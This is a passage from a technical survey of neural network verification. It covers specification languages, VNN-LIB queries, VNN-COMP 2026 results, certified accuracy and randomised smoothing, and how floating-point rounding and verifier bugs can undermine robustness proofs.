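safeInput x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

safeOutput : Tensor Rat [2] -> Bool
safeOutput x =
  -1.25 < (controller (normalise x) ! 0)
          + 2 * (x ! 0) - (x ! 1) < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

Here `x ! 0` is the current reading in metres and `x ! 1` the previous one. The last line states the property positively, with "for all", and the compiler does the negating. It produces two queries for the verifier Marabou, one for each way of breaking the condition. Both limit the two inputs to the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625, which is where −3.25 and 3.25 end up after rescaling. The first query adds the condition

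16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

A reader can check it by hand. A rescaled value x₀ stands for a reading of 8x₀ − 4 metres, so the controlled quantity is y₀ + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4), or 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4. This is at most −1.25 exactly when 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ is at most 2.75. A domain expert can review the Vehicle file but not the query, because the number 2.75 gives no sign that the query is about a road.

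Vehicle can also turn the specification into a loss function for training in TensorFlow and into Agda code for the proof about the car. Without such a tool, developers write the property three times and judge informally that the three versions agree. The proof still relies on two premises outside the specification, that the deployed program rescales its readings exactly as `normalise` does and that the wind and the sensor stay within their assumed limits. For a network that reads camera images, the counterpart of `normalise` would have to turn road scenes into pixels, a problem described in the section on domains.

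CAISAR, a platform from the French research organisation CEA, has a specification language derived from WhyML, a typed language for program verification. The user can name a network, a radius and a file of labelled examples, and write a single goal for the whole data set. CAISAR translates the goal for several verifiers, using VNN-LIB for some. According to the change log of CAISAR (2024), version 2.0 also handles properties that involve several networks, by generating a new ONNX file that contains the networks and parts of the specification. With this kind of merging, which Roy and colleagues criticise, an assessor has to trust CAISAR's translation as well as the verifier. The same version has an ACAS Xu example with explicit functions that convert between physical units and network inputs, which addresses the embedding gap as Vehicle does. But WhyML's types do not include the length of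 an input list, so a length mismatch that Vehicle would report before verification may be found only later.

DNNP is the property language of DNNV, a framework that Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer published in 2021. Users write a property as a Python expression, and DNNV converts it into the input formats of different verifiers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes DNNP as lacking quantifiers and strong typing. DNNP does have a `Forall`, so the criticism about quantifiers presumably means that users cannot place them freely within an expression. Local robustness needs only one "for all", at the front of the property.

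### Which ISO properties fit into a query

Whether a format can express one of the four ISO/IEC properties depends on the exact claim. In the table, "merged" means the developer must first combine several copies of the network, or the network and its environment, into a single ONNX file.

| Claim | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability: one label in a box around a sample | One query | One query | Input bounds and a rival class are enough |
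| Stability: the same for 1,000 samples | 1,000 queries | 1,000 queries | Joining the boxes with "or" would give one verdict for all of them |
| Stability: the largest stable radius | Several | Several | Each query tests only one radius |
| Stability: no two nearby inputs get different labels | Merged | One query | The claim compares two runs of the network |
| Sensitivity: the output stays between two given values | One query | One query | A counterexample is an output below one value or above the other |
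| Sensitivity: a Lipschitz bound with a given L | Merged | One query | The claim compares two runs of the network |
| Relevance: a given set of features is sufficient | One query | One query | Equal upper and lower bounds fix a feature |
| Relevance: a minimal sufficient set | Several | Several | The search needs a query for each feature |
| Relevance: a ranking by Shapley values | Not at all | Not at all | The values are averages over many inputs |
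| Reachability: safety for K steps | Merged | One query with K copies | Each copy's output helps to set the next copy's input |
| Reachability: a given set is an invariant | Merged | One query | A counterexample is a single step out of the set |
| Reachability: the plant follows a differential equation | Not at all | Not at all | Neither version has derivatives |

The two entries for K steps and invariants in version 2.0 assume that the plant's next state can be computed using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Version 2.0 files can contain products of variables, but verifiers need not support them. Tools can now report which parts of the language they accept through a standard command line. Vehicle and CAISAR reduce how much a user has to write, since one statement can cover 1,000 samples, but the verifier still has to solve the resulting queries.

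The ISO/IEC definition of relevance literally requires an ordering of inputs, which never fits into one query. A single query can establish that something exists or that it does not, but proving an ordering requires both. Suppose the developer ranks inputs by the smallest change that flips the label, which at (0.6, 0.2) is 0.25 for x₂ and 0.3 for x₁. To prove this order, she can pick a distance in between, such as 0.27, and run two queries. The query that lets only x₂ vary must return sat, and the one that lets only x₁ vary must return unsat.

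### From an ISO criterion to a query

ISO/IEC wrote the criteria of Part 2 in prose, so an assessor who wants to check one with a verifier has to add what the prose leaves out. For the requirement that a car rotated by up to 5 degrees remains a car, this includes:

- the exact ONNX file, with its opset;
- the photograph, the centre of rotation, the rule for computing pixels that fall between the original ones, and the colour that fills the empty corners;
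- the order and scale of the input values;
- the output that stands for "car", whether the highest or the lowest score wins, and who wins a tie;
- the number type;
- the negated requirement.

Each of these affects what a proof covers. For example, if the network expects brightness from 0 to 1 but the query uses 0 to 255, the proof is about images the network will never receive.

An assessor can also test the query itself. If she deletes the output condition, the verifier has to return sat, because the box contains at least the original sample. This test catches an empty input set, which would otherwise look like a successful proof. For example, if a developer swaps two bounds and requires X_0 to be at least 0.74 and at most 0.46, no input qualifies, and a sound and complete verifier will return unsat for any network. The assessor can then restore the output condition and enlarge the box until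 it includes an input on which the network is known to fail. For the example network, the query at ε = 0.2 has to return sat because the network fails at (0.4, 0.4). If it returns unsat, either the query or the verifier is wrong.

### VNN-COMP

Researchers have compared verifiers in VNN-COMP every year since 2020. Teams propose benchmarks, each with networks, queries and time limits, and the organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer scores 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. An unknown verdict or a timeout scores nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. If tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

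The results of July 2026 cover thirteen tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries:

| Tool | Score | Proved | Violated | Share of queries decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

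α,β-CROWN bounds the output with linear functions and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck's two developers had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write their tool over two months. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and then tries to bound the output, without any splitting, and it still decided almost half of the queries. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including answers without a valid counterexample (a later section covers wrong verdicts).

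Three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. In 2017 some of these queries took days. The best tool decided only 38 of 60 queries about image classifiers, a set its designer had selected to include very hard cases.

The share of queries that a tool decides depends on how people chose the queries. For several image benchmarks, the designers removed the images that a simple method could already verify, and for one of these they also removed most of the images with known counterexamples. The 94% therefore doesn't measure the share of inputs on which the networks are robust, or predict how many queries α,β-CROWN would decide for another network.

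A second track contains six more benchmarks with 245 queries, which fewer teams voted for. Four of the six exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Every benchmark in the main track has a version in each format, and the organisers hope to use only the new one next year. Together the two tracks cover these subjects:

| Subject | Queries |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers and an object detector, around one image | 1,147 |
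| Text classifiers (safeNLP), around one sentence | 1,080 |
| Databases, video streaming, power grids and aircraft maintenance | 325 |
| Artificial or altered networks for testing verifiers | 312 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 286 |
| Controllers and their safety certificates | 202 |
| Malware classifier | 150 |
| Other | 116 |

Ladner and colleagues do not state what share of the properties is local robustness. The first two rows, which contain the benchmarks they describe as built around single samples, make up 2,227 of the 3,618 queries, or 62%. The malware queries, which they list without a description, would raise this to 66% if they are of the same kind. Much of the total comes from safeNLP, whose short time limits allow many small queries. Without safeNLP, the 62% falls to 45%. The safeNLP boxes have no fixed radius. The designers rephrased each sentence in several ways, converted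 every version into 30 numbers with a language model, and took the smallest box that contains them all.

The other sets vary widely in size, and some are far smaller than anything that matters in use. In MetaRoom, an image benchmark, an indoor camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. At the other extreme, each query in cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, covers the controller's entire bounded state space. Cersyve has twelve queries, and its largest system has six state variables.

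## What certified accuracy and pointwise certificates establish

VNN-COMP ranks verifiers by the queries they decide. Developers usually report a network's robustness as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which they have a proof of stability at a stated radius. Anyone who applies this figure to new images is making a statistical estimate, because each proof covers only the inputs within that radius of one test image.

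### Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

A pointwise certificate for a classifier f at an input x is a radius R(x) > 0 and a proof that f gives the same label to every input within that radius of x. *Lipschitz Thinking* distinguishes robustness from certifiability. Training on heavily altered images can make a network hard to fool without providing a way to prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, has an exact certificate at every input, but the radius may be tiny.

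Four measures describe the same test set at a radius ε:

| Measure | Share of test inputs that meet this condition |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | The label is correct |
| Accuracy under attack | The label is correct, and a given attack finds no other label within ε |
| Robust accuracy | The label is correct, and there is no other label within ε |
| Certified accuracy | The label is correct, and R(x) is at least ε |

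None of these can exceed the one above it. Developers rarely know the exact robust accuracy, but attacks give an upper bound on it and proofs give a lower bound, as they do for the safe radius of a single input. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore reports accuracy under attack as an upper limit on the accuracy a complete verifier could certify.

The example network shows how far apart the four can be. Its Lipschitz constant of 2 gives a certificate of |y|/2 at every input. Suppose the test set consists of five inputs with these true classes:

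| Input | True class | Network's label | Certificate | Distance to nearest label change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | A | A | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| (0.1, 0.8) | B | B | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.21) | A | A | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| (0.31, 0.2) | A | A | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | B | A | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Clean accuracy is 80%. At ε = 0.1, an attack that tries 100 random inputs around each sample will almost certainly change the label at (0.31, 0.2), but it misses the failures near (0.5, 0.21) about 88% of the time, so the measured accuracy under attack will probably be 60%. The robust accuracy is 40%. The certified accuracy is only 20% because the certified radius at (0.1, 0.8) is much smaller than the true one, and a complete verifier would raise it to 40%. The last input has the largest certified radius of the five, but it counts towards none of these accuracies because the network misclassifies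 it.

*Lipschitz Thinking* reports a best accuracy under attack of 74% on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. It gives no distance or radius beside that figure, so a reader cannot compare the 74% with any certified accuracy.

### From one perturbation set to future inputs

Suppose a developer reports a certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 test images. Her argument has three steps:

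1. For each of 6,000 correctly classified images, no change within ε alters the label.
2. Those 6,000 images are 60% of the test set.
3. About 60% of future images would also have a correct label and a certificate.

With deterministic certificates, only step 3 needs statistics. If the test images are a random sample of those the network will process in use, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or 0.49 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59.0% to 61.0%.

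Step 1 fails if the certifier is wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes an audit of the reference code for GloRo, the abstaining method of Leino and colleagues. In one demonstration, the program certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. (The next section covers such gaps between a theorem and a program.)

Step 2 is simple arithmetic, but the result depends on which images the developer counts. She might include images whose certified label is wrong, or leave out images that her method handles badly. If she tries twenty networks on the same test images and reports the best one, part of its score is luck, and the interval no longer holds.

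Step 3 has the most ways to fail. It usually assumes that inputs are independent and identically distributed. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for a reliability claim, this means a frozen system in an unchanging environment. If 30% of future images show fog, and the network has no certificates in fog, a certified share of 60% in clear weather becomes 42% overall. Dependence between images also makes the estimate less precise. If the 10,000 test images are 50 nearly identical frames from each of 200 drives, they carry about as much information as 200 images, and the interval widens to roughly 53% to 67%.

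Developers can test step 3 on images that nobody used during development. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) fixed its method before opening CIFAR-10.2, a separate test set of 2,000 images. Ordinary randomised smoothing, described below, gave a correct and certified answer at radius 0.2 for 948 of them (47.4%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 50%). This is better evidence about new images than another run on the familiar test set, but it covers only images collected the way those in CIFAR-10.2 were.

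Even a sound estimate of certified accuracy may be far below what a safety case needs. A certified accuracy of 60% leaves 40% of inputs without any guarantee. Zhao and colleagues measure reliability by the probability that the network fails on a random input in use, and give 10⁻⁴ as an example bound. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in 10,000 lacks a correct certificate, a developer would need about 30,000 independent inputs, all correctly classified and certified.

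They conclude that proofs of local robustness cannot justify a system's safety by themselves. They use the proofs as one source of initial confidence, for example that the failure probability is below some bound, and update that confidence with operational data. Where this initial knowledge is incomplete, they assume the least favourable case consistent with it. This gives local proofs a sensible role, but someone still has to judge how much confidence a given certified accuracy justifies.

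### Certificates from random noise

A deterministic certificate requires a bound on what the network can do, which is hard to obtain for a large network that nobody designed for the purpose. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by building a new classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f. Their smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes every input value. If the most frequent class has a probability of at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g keeps its label within a Euclidean radius of

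R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16.

The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with p. When an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the noisy copies move with it. The class loses the most probability if its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. Its probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from p alone.

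The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the example network f. With σ = 0.1, f labels about 98% of the noisy copies of (0.6, 0.2) as A, which gives g a certified radius of about 0.20 at that point. f also labels (0.56, 0.44) as A, but it assigns A to only about 42% of that point's noisy copies, so g labels the point B. If a company certifies g but installs f in its product, the certificate does not cover the product.

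Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the program used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. It abstained if the bound was 1/2 or less. Step 1 of the developer's argument therefore needs statistics as well. The program has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate on each image, or at most ten false certificates on average over 10,000 images. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues call the resulting share "approximate" certified accuracy. The 0.1% chance of error comes from the noise drawn for each image and is separate from the 95% interval, which concerns the choice of test images.

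Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz certificates in the section on sensitivity. As *Lipschitz Thinking* explains, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier, and R is again a margin divided by a rate. Because smoothing's rate is known exactly, only the margin has to be estimated, whereas deterministic methods compute the margin exactly and have to bound the rate.

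Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would require many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. If all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the program can certify a radius of about 3.81σ at 99.9% confidence, and still about 3.64σ if it allows only a one-in-a-million chance of error. Their objection to the computing time is stronger. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying all 50,000 validation images takes over 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time. Most researchers therefore certify a small subset.

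Some newer methods need less sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast, by passing the noise through a locally linearised version of the network. Networks are not linear in general, so an assessor should ask for a proof that the approximation never overstates p.

### New inputs, other perturbations and hidden classes

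During operation, nobody knows the true class of a new image. A certifier can still compute a radius for it, but this only shows that changes within that radius would not alter the predicted label. The developer can use the test set to estimate how often certified images are classified correctly. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 test images are certified and classified correctly, and 300 are certified but misclassified. Then about 95% of new certified images will be classified correctly, provided that conditions stay the same. If 2,000 certified images were misclassified instead of 300, the certified accuracy would still be 60%, but the share of certified images classified correctly would fall to 75%, so developers should report both numbers.

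An attacker may also have altered the image before the network receives it. The reference input (0.6, 0.2) has a certificate of 0.15, so moving it by 0.1 to (0.5, 0.3) cannot change the label. But y is only 0.1 at the new point, so the certificate there falls to 0.05. An operator who accepts only images with a certificate of at least 0.1 would reject this one, although its label is unchanged. To guarantee that an altered image passes such a check, the original must have a Lipschitz certificate of at least twice the radius.

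Smoothing has a similar weakness. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays within the certified radius can push p close to 1/2 and make the classifier abstain most of the time. The proof rules out a wrong label but not frequent abstention, which may also be a problem for a car that relies on the classifier to read signs.

A certificate establishes nothing about changes outside its perturbation set. For 32 by 32 colour images, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to 5 brightness steps per colour value, because the largest such change has a Euclidean size of about 1.09. It does not cover every change of up to 8 steps, which can reach a size of 1.74.

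An average can also hide a class that has no certificates. If eight of ten equally common classes have a certified accuracy of 75% and the other two have 0%, the average is 60%. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the test set can move the average by at most one percentage point, even if the network fails on all of it. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* lists its CIFAR-10.2 results by class, and other researchers could do the same with no extra work. But each class there has only 200 images, so a certified accuracy of 60% for one class has a confidence interval of about 53% to 67%.

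### Current certified results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues have the leading results for deterministic certificates under the Euclidean distance, using networks with up to two billion weights whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. For smoothing, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) put a denoising program in front of the base classifier and train the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*). ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Each table entry gives certified accuracy, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

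| Images | Euclidean radius | Deterministic (Hu and colleagues) | Smoothing (best in Hedayatnia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | 81.7 / 92.7 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | – | 74.9 / 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 (72/255) | 68.6 / 92.7 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | 55.8 / 92.7 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | – | 63.4 / 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | – | 54.6 / 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | – | 46.6 / 75.2 |
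| ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | 41.2 / 57.0 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | – | 74 / 79 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4 / 41.0 | 64 / 79 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | – | 40 / 68 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | – | 29 / 68 |

Because these radii are Euclidean, 36/255 allows all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by only about 0.65 brightness steps each.

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen substantially since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 64% at radius 1.0, but they certified only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the 95% interval is about 54% to 73%. Their lead over the best earlier method in their comparison is five points at that radius, well within this uncertainty. The gap of more than 40 points to the deterministic result is far too large to be chance, but their method requires 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph, and its certificate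 holds only with a stated confidence.

On the 500 CIFAR-10 images certified in one comparison, a smoothing method from 2019 still has the best figures at radii 0.25 and 0.5. All the smoothing methods used the same base network, which makes the comparison fairer, but a larger network might do better.

Certifying larger radii usually lowers clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for radius 0.14 and another for radius 1.0, and the second network's clean accuracy is 16 points lower. In smoothing, more noise permits larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The rows of the table therefore describe several classifiers, and no single product would achieve all the results. The deterministic CIFAR-10 network's score is also partly due to generated training images. The best clean accuracy Hu and colleagues report without such images is 85.0%, from a smaller network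 with a certified accuracy of 73.2% at radius 0.14.

At radius 3.0, the number of samples limits what can be certified. With 10,000 noisy copies, σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence, a photograph can reach this radius only if at most three copies get a different label. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25, which is a radius of 8σ. Under the formula of Cohen and colleagues, certifying that radius would take about 10¹⁶ samples per image, so the certificate must rest on a different argument, which an assessor would have to check. The paper claims the best results among the methods it compares, but its certified accuracy of 44.3% at radius 0.75 is about ten points below the figure in the table.

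Under L∞, the method with the highest certified accuracy depends on the radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its comparison omits that radius and covers ReLU networks at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 1/255 on downscaled ImageNet images. A Euclidean certificate also yields one for L∞, since changing each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 4 brightness steps keeps it within a Euclidean distance of 0.87 from the original. The smoothed classifier with 46.6% at radius 1.0 therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 46.6% at an L∞ radius of 4/255, with the same confidence and on the same 500 images.

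## The network that was proved and the program that runs

A certificate describes a mathematical function, so it applies to a product only if the product's program behaves like that function. This condition fails if rounding in the program changes a label or if engineers alter the network when they install it. The certificate also fails if a bug in the verifier made the proof invalid.

### Rounding and the order of addition

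Most neural network programs use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 binary digits and round the result of every operation. The number 16,777,217 needs 25 binary digits, so the program rounds it to 16,777,216. Working from left to right, it therefore computes

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

If it does the subtraction first and adds 1 afterwards, it gets 1.

The order of operations can also change a label in the example network. At (0.45, 0.35), the corner of the box with ε = 0.15, y reduces to x₁ − x₂ − 0.1. This is exactly 0, and the tie goes to B. A 64-bit program stores 0.45, 0.35 and 0.1 as the nearest binary fractions. Subtracting x₂ first then gives about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the label A, while subtracting 0.1 first gives 0 and the label B. The verifier's counterexample is therefore real for only one of two programs that compute the same formula.

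Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.9374999 at about x = 15.000003.

### False proofs for deployed networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that refuted the proofs of two verifiers. They looked for cases where the nearest label change lay almost exactly at the edge of the perturbation set, so that a tiny rounding error determines the label. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that a complete verifier missed because of rounding in its own solver.

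More precise arithmetic in the verifier would fix the second problem but not the first. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact function, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program could produce. They altered a digit-recognition network so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of its additions. One variant labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, labelled 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

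They then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the hidden behaviour in the precision variant and in the hardest of three order variants, but detected it in the easiest. The hardest variant did not misbehave in any of the eight software and hardware combinations they tried, so its failure remains hypothetical. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complex system might use. They expect practical soundness to require strong assumptions about deployment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly.

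These networks were built to deceive, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also examined ordinary ones, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. For three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only at Euclidean radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, he attacked every certified test image and found no false certificates. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009.

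Murray then altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors by a factor of about a million. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were demonstrably false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. Rounding is therefore a small risk for a developer who certifies her own 32-bit network at ordinary radii, but a larger one for an assessor who receives the weights from someone with a reason to cheat.

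### Adding rounding to the certificate

Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant can account for it. Murray keeps the constant L of the exact network and separately bounds the rounding error over the whole perturbation set. Suppose the example program computes y = 0.3 at the reference input, and rounding can move y by up to 0.01 at any input in the set. The error can occur at both the reference input and the altered one, so the certified radius falls from 0.15 to (0.3 − 0.02)/2 = 0.14.

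The table shows how this reduces certified accuracy, in per cent. For the last column, the certifier also runs each network in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the measurements to tighten its bounds.

| Data | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |
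| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 0.3 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 0.3 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the images have 3,072 input values and the radius is small, which makes the rounding bound large compared with the change in output that the certificate has to allow for. Network size does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture and loses less than one point.

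The image networks from earlier work have eight to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 512 units. Certifying one input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after up to about three minutes of preparation per network. GPUPoly, a competing tool, loses far more certified accuracy when it has to account for 32-bit rounding. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray counted only part of its rounding error. Neither tool loses any certified accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic, but both fail to certify any inputs in 16-bit arithmetic.

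Murray proved his theorems in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The certifier that produced the table is a separate Python program, which he audited and compared with the verified one but did not prove correct.

### Conversion, compilation and quantisation

Developers usually change a network's form between training and use. They export it to ONNX, a step that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes as largely manual and unverified. The software that runs the ONNX file may then fuse layers, for example by merging a convolution with the normalisation that follows it. On a graphics processor, it may also choose between several convolution algorithms. These algorithms give the same result in exact arithmetic but round differently, and ONNX does not fix the order of operations.

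Conversion can also introduce errors unrelated to rounding. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, point out that an exporter that records a single run of the network can miss branches the run did not take. Another possible error is padding the edges of an image incorrectly. In both cases the file still loads and runs, and a verifier can prove properties of it, but they are properties of the wrong network.

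Quantisation changes the function itself by replacing floating-point weights with integers, usually 8-bit, that represent multiples of a fixed step. Suppose a developer rounds the constant 0.1 in the example network to a multiple of 1/128 and leaves everything else exact. The constant becomes about 0.1016, and the maximal radius around the reference input falls from 0.15 to about 0.149. With steps of 1/8, the constant becomes 0.125 and the radius falls to 0.1375. The property proved at ε = 0.14 is then false for the quantised network, which gives −0.005 at the corner (0.46, 0.34).

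Integers have an advantage for verification because the order of addition doesn't affect the result, provided no sum overflows. But the usual verifiers reason about real numbers, so researchers use other methods for quantised networks, such as integer programming or SMT solvers that model individual bits. For some networks with single-bit weights, verification reduces to a pure logic problem.

A developer does not always have to repeat the whole proof after converting a network. At ε = 0.14, the original y is never below 0.02. If she proves that the converted network's output differs from the original's by less than 0.02 throughout the box, the label is still A everywhere. With the constant at 0.125, the difference is 0.025, so this argument correctly fails. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this comparison as a property of two networks.

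In the draft of Part 3, ISO recommends statistical methods to assess how a change of arithmetic or technology stack affects the network, and to check that the network still meets the thresholds from validation. "Such an assessment" must account for the change of arithmetic in each operator and the reordering of numerical expressions, where applicable. Read literally, this requirement binds only developers who follow the recommendation. The draft refers to subclause 7.4 of Part 2 for details of the transformations, but that subclause is not in the free preview.

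A statistical check is a sensible way to find a conversion that has ruined a network's accuracy. It cannot restore a proof, though.

### When the verifier is wrong

Even a correct method can produce a false proof if its code takes a shortcut. To bound a Lipschitz constant, for example, a program has to approximate each layer's norm. Murray notes that power iteration, a common way to do this, approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, the Lipschitz bound is too small and every certified radius may be too large. Gram iteration approaches the true value from above, so stopping early only makes the certified radii smaller than necessary.

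Most tools in VNN-COMP 2026 lost points for incorrect answers, and some disagreements between tools come from rounding. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same query. Ladner and colleagues report that a counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly. The organisers recompute the network's output for that input in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't count its counterexample as refuting another tool's proof.

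Two tools can therefore still both score when their answers contradict each other. At ε = 0.14999, the lowest y in the example network is 0.00002. The property is true, but a tool that offers the corner where y is lowest as a counterexample would be within the tolerance.

More seriously, when no tool in the competition finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unchallenged. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

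Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether verifiers are sound. They trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs and to resist attacks elsewhere, so that a verifier's quick search for counterexamples would not find the planted ones. They also included ordinary queries so that developers could not assume that every property was false. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A version later entered the competition, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every query in that version has a counterexample, so developers can know the correct answers in advance. Passing the benchmark is useful evidence that a tool is sound but does not prove it, because it shows only that the tool avoided the bugs these networks trigger.

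### Proofs that another program can check

A proof is harder to check than a counterexample. The verifier has to save the proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. For linear constraints, the saved proof can be a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

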